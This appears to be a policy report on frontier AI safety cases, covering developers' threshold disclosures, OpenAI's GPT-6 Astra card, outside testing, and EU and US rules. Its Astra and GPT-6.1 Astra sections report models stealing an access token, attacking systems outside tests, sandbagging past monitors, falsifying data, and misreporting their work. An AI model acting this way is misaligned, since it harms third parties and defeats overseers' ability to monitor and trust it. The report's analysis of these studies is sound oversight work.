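Practice in 2026 mostly supports his doubts about high assurance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't commit to anything like his standard in their policies, and Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise of an affirmative case. This doesn't prove his forecast, which is about more capable systems.

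Companies did pause in 2026, but the circumstances fit his argument fairly well. OpenAI paused twice, each time after models had already got out of their test or training environments, rather than because reviewers had found a safety case too weak.

Anthropic's reports give some support to the other view. Growing uncertainty led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk, and METR could say exactly which arguments it found inadequate. This would have been harder for outsiders if the company had only asserted that its models were safe. A low-confidence case is only worth the effort if it can change a decision about a release, and it is unclear whether the higher rating changed any. A company could make such changes more likely by deciding beforehand how much confidence it needs for each kind of release.

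## What have developers published when their models reached a threshold?

A developer's announcement that a model has reached a threshold can mean different things. The model may have crossed an alert threshold, which is only a warning. The developer may have found the tests inconclusive and treated the level as reached, applying the safeguards as a precaution. Or the developer may have declared the level reached, which means it accepts that the model has the dangerous capability.

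| Date | Model | What the developer reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Alert |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter protections for weapons risks, threshold neither confirmed nor ruled out | Precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber and CBRN alert thresholds crossed; CBRN CCL at first in doubt, later ruled out | Alert |
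| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber alert threshold crossed, no CCL reached | Alert |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber alert threshold crossed, cyber CCL not reached | Alert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (biology and chemistry) | High | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (cyber) | Critical | Declared reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Various thresholds not ruled out | In doubt |

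### Google's alerts

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the version updated on 9 May, the company promised a detailed technical report only once per model family.

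Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of these early alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, and Google then confirmed that it was below the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the subject of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), crossed the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN. At first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the CBRN CCL, but after further analysis concluded that it had not.

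Gemini 3 Pro again crossed the cyber alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's test of hacking skills, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google used the attack studies described earlier to interpret such scores. Those studies covered more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, but Google asked only one or two experts about each attack, so its cost estimates rest on few opinions.

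The CBRN result is harder to interpret because Google revised its framework after Deep Think crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro didn't cross the threshold, even though it scored significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. The change may be justified, because a model can know more biology without giving a novice usable instructions, and Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved attackers time. But the result is less reassuring if it reflects a change in the threshold rather than a model that is less helpful to attackers, and readers would need to compare the old and new thresholds to know how much each contributed.

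Google also used outside testers, who found that the model saved time for technically trained people seeking chemical or biological weapons, but gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for misuse with radiological and nuclear weapons as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. Google didn't name the testers. thezvi objects that readers therefore can't check whether the testers are trustworthy, and thinks known testers should at least be able to confirm the basic facts when the model comes out.

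Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for its next model, in February. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, the model crossed the cyber alert threshold but didn't reach the CCL. On 29 July, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only one full framework report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google doesn't seem to have published a safety case for any Gemini model. It reported that no model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a critical capability level, so its rules didn't require a safety case. If those assessments were right, Google followed its framework. But in that case the requirement has had little practical effect. Outsiders have no example of what Google considers an adequate safety case, and they can't see how it would argue that its cyber safeguards are good enough. Google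 says in the Gemini 3 Pro report that these safeguards substantially reduce the risk, a conclusion that a safety case would have to support.

Gemini 4 Argon's assessment was inconclusive, and version 3.1 of the framework has a gap for such cases. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains that it labels such a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. Read strictly, the current rules would let Google release such a model with safeguards but no safety case. Requiring one would make more sense, since a written argument is most useful when test results are inconclusive.

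### Anthropic's precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for earlier models. Anthropic required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, so it activated the protections as a precaution. They included classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time and tighter security for the model's weights.

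This approach let Anthropic's staff improve the safeguards without first determining what the model could do, but they also didn't know how much risk the safeguards had to remove. In the earlier example with 200 attempts a year, a developer that didn't know whether the unprotected model added four attacks or none could assume four and argue that the better safeguards would reduce this to at most 0.2. A precautionary activation can therefore support a safety case, but only if the developer makes such a worst-case estimate and explains why it is high enough.

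Anthropic published a good deal of evidence about the model. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rates Anthropic's biological and chemical testing as highly detailed and Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Anthropic reported at least ten evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people with acquiring bioweapons and an attack on the model by experts from Deloitte. The ratings measure how much the companies disclosed about their tests, not how well they argued that the remaining risk was acceptable.

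In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 in its CB-1 category, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and argued that the remaining risk of misuse was acceptable. The strength of that argument depends on the same estimates as the uplift model by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues.

### How OpenAI found Astra to be Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. While still unsure, it strengthened its internal controls and paused any Astra work that didn't meet them. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) together two days later, so outsiders had no time to examine the detailed evidence beforehand.

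Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

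The strongest evidence came from long attempts on real software. Human experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

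Irregular, a security company, tested Astra independently. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the detailed examples OpenAI gives are one browser and one operating system, so the public evidence doesn't quite establish that Astra meets the definition. OpenAI may have further evidence that it hasn't published, or it may have chosen to be cautious. Wrongly finding Critical is better than wrongly finding High, because a Critical finding adds duties that a wrong finding of High would have removed.

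In the same system card, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The model was above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of these may have become too easy, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion. One test also shows how safety training can hide a capability. Astra correctly answered 63% of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Counting refusals this way probably overstates Astra's knowledge, but the lower score could have led OpenAI to mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge.

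### The argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI's top-level claim is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI divides the cyber risk into people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

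Four outside companies attacked these safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal testers, who had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks. The company then added protections against them. The outside companies' result is less reassuring because the internal testers found weaknesses.

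Verified security professionals can use Astra with fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals to protect against a verified user who turns malicious. A safety case would need a separate branch for these users, arguing that OpenAI can identify trustworthy users, keep criminals out of their accounts and notice misuse.

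To address unauthorised actions, OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol and that monitoring would catch much of what alignment training missed. In one test, it gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol attacked them in about 55% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Its monitor flagged 34 serious acts by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. *Path to Astra* and the system card both treat monitoring as a second layer, because it can't replace good alignment.

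That second layer has become weaker. Astra can do more work without writing down its reasoning and has better control over what it writes. When OpenAI's researchers told it to do badly on a programming test without getting caught, the first stage of the company's monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of the failures. The researchers concluded that they probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. This also affects the capability findings, because OpenAI relied partly on test scores to place Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI research, and a model could get low scores by secretly underperforming. OpenAI showed only that Astra can do this when told to, and found no evidence that it does so on its own.

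OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment results were better than Sol's. But a model that could hide bad intentions might both pass the alignment tests and get past the monitor. OpenAI's argument is stronger for open cyberattacks, which are visible in the model's actions, than for subtle sabotage. In the hacking test, a monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every attack that OpenAI had instructed Astra to make. However, the monitor used after release runs alongside the model and can't always stop it in time. For some connections through OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but can't pause the task.

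To its credit, OpenAI lists the weaker monitoring among the most important facts about the release in its *Safety overview* (2026). Transformer interprets the same evidence as showing a dangerous model that researchers can't understand or confidently control. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* objects to broad claims about alignment based on counting flags in everyday tasks. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

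### What outside testers could not establish

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside systems in 2 of 500 runs.

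These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks. Astra may follow clear limits better than Sol but be more likely to exploit vague ones. If so, the safety of a deployment depends heavily on how well users write their instructions.

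The institute couldn't say how Astra would behave outside a simulation. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes identified real errors in it. If Astra attacked only because it correctly believed the environment was fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It also hadn't completed its tests of whether Astra can evade monitors while acting as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

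Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high setting and in 51% at the highest. Because Astra mentioned this so often and the testing period was short, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either that the model is aligned or that it isn't.

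SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, tested the biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Its answers to the other 17.1% may not all be dangerous, because answers can differ greatly in how much they help. Someone would have to judge those answers to know how much risk they pose.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

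In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done.

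The model had improved in another way, becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks, a tendency OpenAI calls "model laziness". The same persistence can lead a model to carry on without permission or, Mint reports, use outside tools when that is unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

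The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even one with a planned date. It was based on how the model behaved, not on a new capability threshold. But OpenAI explained it mainly through Jain's comments to the Wall Street Journal, which don't show how much worse the new model was. Astra met the bar and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't, but without comparable figures for both, outsiders can't tell where the bar is or whether OpenAI would apply it the same way next time.

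### How the public documents compare with a safety case

Five questions taken from the earlier tests of strength give a rough comparison of the most detailed Google and OpenAI documents described here.

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro framework report | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear claim? | Yes: the model reached no CCL, so deployment is acceptable | Yes: the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but "sufficiently" has no stated limit |
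| Does the developer explain its reasoning? | Partly: it links tests to threat models, then relies on expert judgement | Partly: it matches safeguards to two pathways, but doesn't combine them into an estimate of the remaining risk |
| Does it give contrary evidence? | Some, including the cyber alert and a moderate rating from outside testers | A great deal, including weaker monitoring and the simulated attacks |
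| Does it state its assumptions? | Some, such as the uncertainty of its harm estimates and its reliance on tests of an earlier version | Some, such as the view that an attacker needs repeated help to make a biological weapon |
| Did outsiders review it? | Unnamed organisations tested the model | Named organisations tested the model and described the limits of their work |

OpenAI's card is stronger than Google's document on contrary evidence and outside testing. OpenAI also had more to prove, because it was releasing a model that it had declared Critical, while Google was arguing that its model lacked the dangerous capabilities. Neither document makes a complete safety case. The Astra card contains most of the evidence, but readers have to work out how much each layer reduces the risk and whether the layers would fail together.

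Anthropic's precautionary activation does less well on the first question, because it made clear which protections applied to Opus 4 but left open whether the model needed them. The Future of Life Institute's comparison suggests that Anthropic's published tests did better on evidence and outside involvement.

The companies' private documents may be better than these public ones. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The full report may include the missing estimate of the remaining risk, and Google may have written internal arguments that it hasn't mentioned. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight public documents from four developers, Samadi observes that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside the company.

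Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the name of unpatched software, but a much weaker reason to withhold the structure of a safety argument. OpenAI could publish how much risk it was willing to accept, which safeguards it relied on and what finding would have stopped the release, without telling an attacker how to get past the safeguards.

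## Who reviews a safety case, and does any law require one?

A developer's own employees review its safety case first, and usually no one else reviews it afterward. Neither the European Union nor California requires a company to get official approval of its safety case before releasing a model, although the EU's code of practice comes close to requiring companies to write one.

### Who decides inside each company

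| Company | Who reviews the argument | Who decides | Who could overrule the decision | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance function | The same body | Presumably senior management, but no outsider | The deployment can't go ahead, but development can continue |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board | No deployment until further measures sufficiently reduce the risk |
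| Anthropic | Internal teams, with METR for some reports | Anthropic's leadership | The board | No fixed consequence, because a risk report has no pass mark |

OpenAI has the clearest chain of command: its leaders may approve a release that the advisory group opposed, and the board may then reverse their decision. OpenAI's governance framework for Californian and European law says that the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes, though they are still part of the same group of companies.

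The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. This is an unusual check, but it influences a release only indirectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. A safety case with a stated limit would answer that objection, since everyone would know in advance which result meant stopping.

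### When the author, the reviewer and the beneficiary are one company

Even an honest reviewer inside a company has a conflict of interest, because the company gets most of the profit from a release while outsiders suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose a reviewer asks for three more weeks of tests on a model that would earn $50 million a week. The tests would probably lead to better safeguards and cut the chance of a $30 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1%. The delay costs the company $150 million and its customers, say, another $50 million. It prevents $300 million of expected damage, so society gains $100 million overall.

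The tests can still cost the company more than they save it. If it expects lawsuits to make it pay for a tenth of the damage, the tests save it only $30 million, while the delay costs it $150 million. Even if everyone is honest, the reviewer can lose the argument when managers ask whether the tests are really necessary, because there is no actual attack to point to.

Stronger liability would narrow the difference. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every safety law. He doesn't think liability is enough on its own, and thezvi agrees on both points. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model helped their attacker.

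British regulators deal with the conflict through their power to refuse a safety case. An offshore operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and doing so is an offence. A nuclear operator needs a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can hold up a project at set stages until it is satisfied with the operator's case. Inspectors question the document and visit the site. Operators pay for much of this work but can't choose their inspectors. After acceptance, an offshore operator must still review its case thoroughly at least every five years.

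### Government testers, auditors and embedded evaluators

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test frontier models. They mostly test what companies agree to share, and neither issues a licence.

Two chief executives have proposed stronger government review, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. In June, Amodei had argued for a federal agency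 like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Under either plan, the company would no longer be the only one deciding whether to release a model, but the 30 days in Hassabis's plan is a short time to examine a long safety case and repeat its most important tests.

If licensed auditors reviewed safety cases, the government would not have to employ all the experts itself. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. An auditor with the right to see raw results could discover, for example, that a developer had tested its monitor only on openly harmful requests. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so a lenient firm might win more customers than a strict one. A licensing body would need the power to revoke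 the licenses of auditors who approve bad cases, or to assign auditors to companies itself.

Embedded evaluators would review safety from within an AI company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place among a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same.

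On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

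METR is the only organisation so far with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval but see less. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independently evaluated" can therefore mean different things, so it helps readers of a safety case to know who could have stopped the evaluator from reporting unfavourable findings.

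*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists independence among Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, so they shouldn't own shares in the company. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Embedding evaluators lets a few outsiders read the full argument and tell everyone else whether it holds.

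A team of six can't read everything, though. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and that supervisors have decades of experience. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and would treat its findings as pilot results. thezvi adds that, to protect their intellectual property, companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised. A more basic difference from banking is that bank supervisors have the state's power behind them, while the reported terms give METR a right to publish but no right to stop a release.

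By December 2026, Anthropic had embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to do the same and had announced outside assessments. Google had made a more general pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. None of the companies had agreed to let an outsider veto a release.

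### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the closest legal equivalent to a safety case for frontier AI.

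Under the chapter, a developer has to define risk tiers based on what models can do, decide what would make each risk acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. It then has to explain the decision in a Model Report. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
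- an account of how the company reached its decision, including whether outsiders contributed
- the evidence from its risk assessment, and a description of its safeguards

A safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's tier for dangerous cyber capabilities begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 30%. The developer adds ten percentage points for better tools after release and five for abilities that its testers failed to draw out. That brings the estimate to 45%, still below the tier. If a new tool raised the score by 15 points instead of ten, the estimate would reach 50% and the justification would fail. The developer should therefore name an improvement of that size as a condition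 for reopening the report, which would give the regulator much more information than a statement such as "we will monitor developments."

The report comes close to the definition of a safety case, since it has a claim (the risks are acceptable), an argument, evidence and limits on how long the argument is valid. Unlike Google's own rule, the requirement also applies to models below a critical capability level. Because Google has signed the code, it has to justify the risks of such a model to the EU in writing if the model is powerful enough for the law to cover it. The code allows less work for models similarly safe to, or safer than, ones already assessed.

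The code has two weaknesses. It lets each developer set the standard of acceptable risk that its own models must meet, and it doesn't prescribe a step-by-step structure that would make gaps in the argument easy to see. A "detailed justification" could be an argument connecting each claim to its evidence, or it could be a set of test results followed by a confident conclusion, with no explanation of how the results support it.

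METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the code leaves open. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the code. In the example, a model reaches a cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the weights against most malicious attackers and check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities. METR says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could complete every section of the outline and still have an unsafe model.

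OpenAI has adopted the code's central requirement almost word for word. It promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification may no longer hold. It also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a sensible starting point for a safety margin.

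Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally before the model goes on the EU market. They don't need the office's approval or a reply before releasing the model. The public may see only a summary, and the code doesn't require one unless it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, enough to outweigh the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early. The Commission would normally use these powers after a model's release, whereas a British offshore inspector can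 object before a platform starts up.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does, but it has no specific duty to write the justification that the code describes.

### What California and New York require

A law can require a company to publish its safety rules, follow them, let an auditor check them, or argue that a particular model is safe enough. The first two requirements are much more common than the last.

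| Duty | EU code, for companies that sign it | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | A summary, where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have outsiders check | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | No; the company must say how far it used outside evaluators | No general duty to hire an auditor |
| Argue that a model's risks are acceptable | Yes, in the Model Report | No; it must publish summaries of its risk assessments | No |

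California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and release a report with every new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some pre-release risks that Google's misuse rules leave out.

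SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore covers harms below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company has to assess these risks and publish a summary, but it doesn't have to show that the risks are acceptable. The state can't block a release on the grounds that the company's reasoning is poor.

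SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a company commits in its framework to preparing a safety case at a certain capability level, skipping the safety case would break the law. California could therefore enforce a commitment that it did not require the company to make. But companies can leave such commitments out of their SB 53 frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI did much the same, which thezvi describes as one submission for the law and another "for real".

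SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with some protection for statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, a three-week delay cost the company $150 million, so a fine of that size wouldn't change the decision, though the damage to the company's reputation might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with generally 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable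 risk of critical harm, and a developer would have needed something like a safety case to defend itself under that rule. The amendments seem to have removed the ban.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between the pace of progress and the state of safety. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). State bodies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and the authorities could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept up.

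Amodei suggests a speed limit under which a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. In Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, he adds that an authority could extend the wait considerably. The wait could give reviewers time to read a safety case before the model starts doing AI research. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

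The proposal doesn't clearly require a safety case, because a risk assessment can conclude that a risk is high, and a blocking power would put the burden on the state to show that a model is too dangerous. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft bill by Anthropic from October would let the authorities block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

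Altman and Brockman's proposal for successive capability thresholds is closer to a safety case on this point, because a developer that couldn't demonstrate sufficient safeguards would have to wait. But someone would still have to define "sufficient", and the definition would be of little use if each company wrote its own.

A standards body could supply a common definition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies to create one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

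SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The founders didn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would make it harder for such competitors to help set the standards.

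SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. A government agency oversees FINRA and can overrule it, but nobody would have that power over SAFA. SAFA might still raise standards by publishing what a good safety case contains. But it would move the conflict of interest from one company to three, unless its board and auditors were free to embarrass the companies that fund it. The choice of experts is also awkward, because the list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, whose organisation would presumably want SAFA's certification.

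Other governments may act first. On 10 November, Australia announced plans for mandatory protections and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and publish their frameworks. The government hasn't published a draft law, and the duties it has listed don't include arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

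In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a strong law is still unlikely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably achievable. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. Some legislators also think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

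### The case against requiring safety cases by law

The most obvious objection to requiring safety cases is the time and money they take. Anthropic's first misalignment case took six months, and companies now release important models more often than that. Requiring a new six-month case for every model would either stop most releases or lead companies to hastily copy old documents. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small companies, as California does, and by letting developers revise an existing case when little has changed. For a company that earns billions from a model, the salaries of the people who write the case are a minor expense. Delaying the release costs the company far more, although the public sometimes needs that delay.

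Regulators in other industries have learned to manage the problem of secrecy. A full safety case may describe jailbreaks, weak points in a monitor and the layout of a company's security, so every extra copy gives spies another target. But a developer can show the most sensitive parts to a few inspectors on its own premises. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to keep the full case from the public than to keep it from everyone outside the company.

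Supporters of regulation also worry about a lack of expertise. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. An official who doesn't understand the evidence may approve a bad case, and the company can then advertise the approval, much as QinetiQ's signature reassured the Ministry of Defence about the Nimrod. A government could charge developers for the cost of review, as Britain does offshore, and offer salaries high enough to hire people who might otherwise work for the companies. It would still need several years to build a good team. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that a small group of experts can find serious gaps in the meantime, if the company lets them see the evidence.

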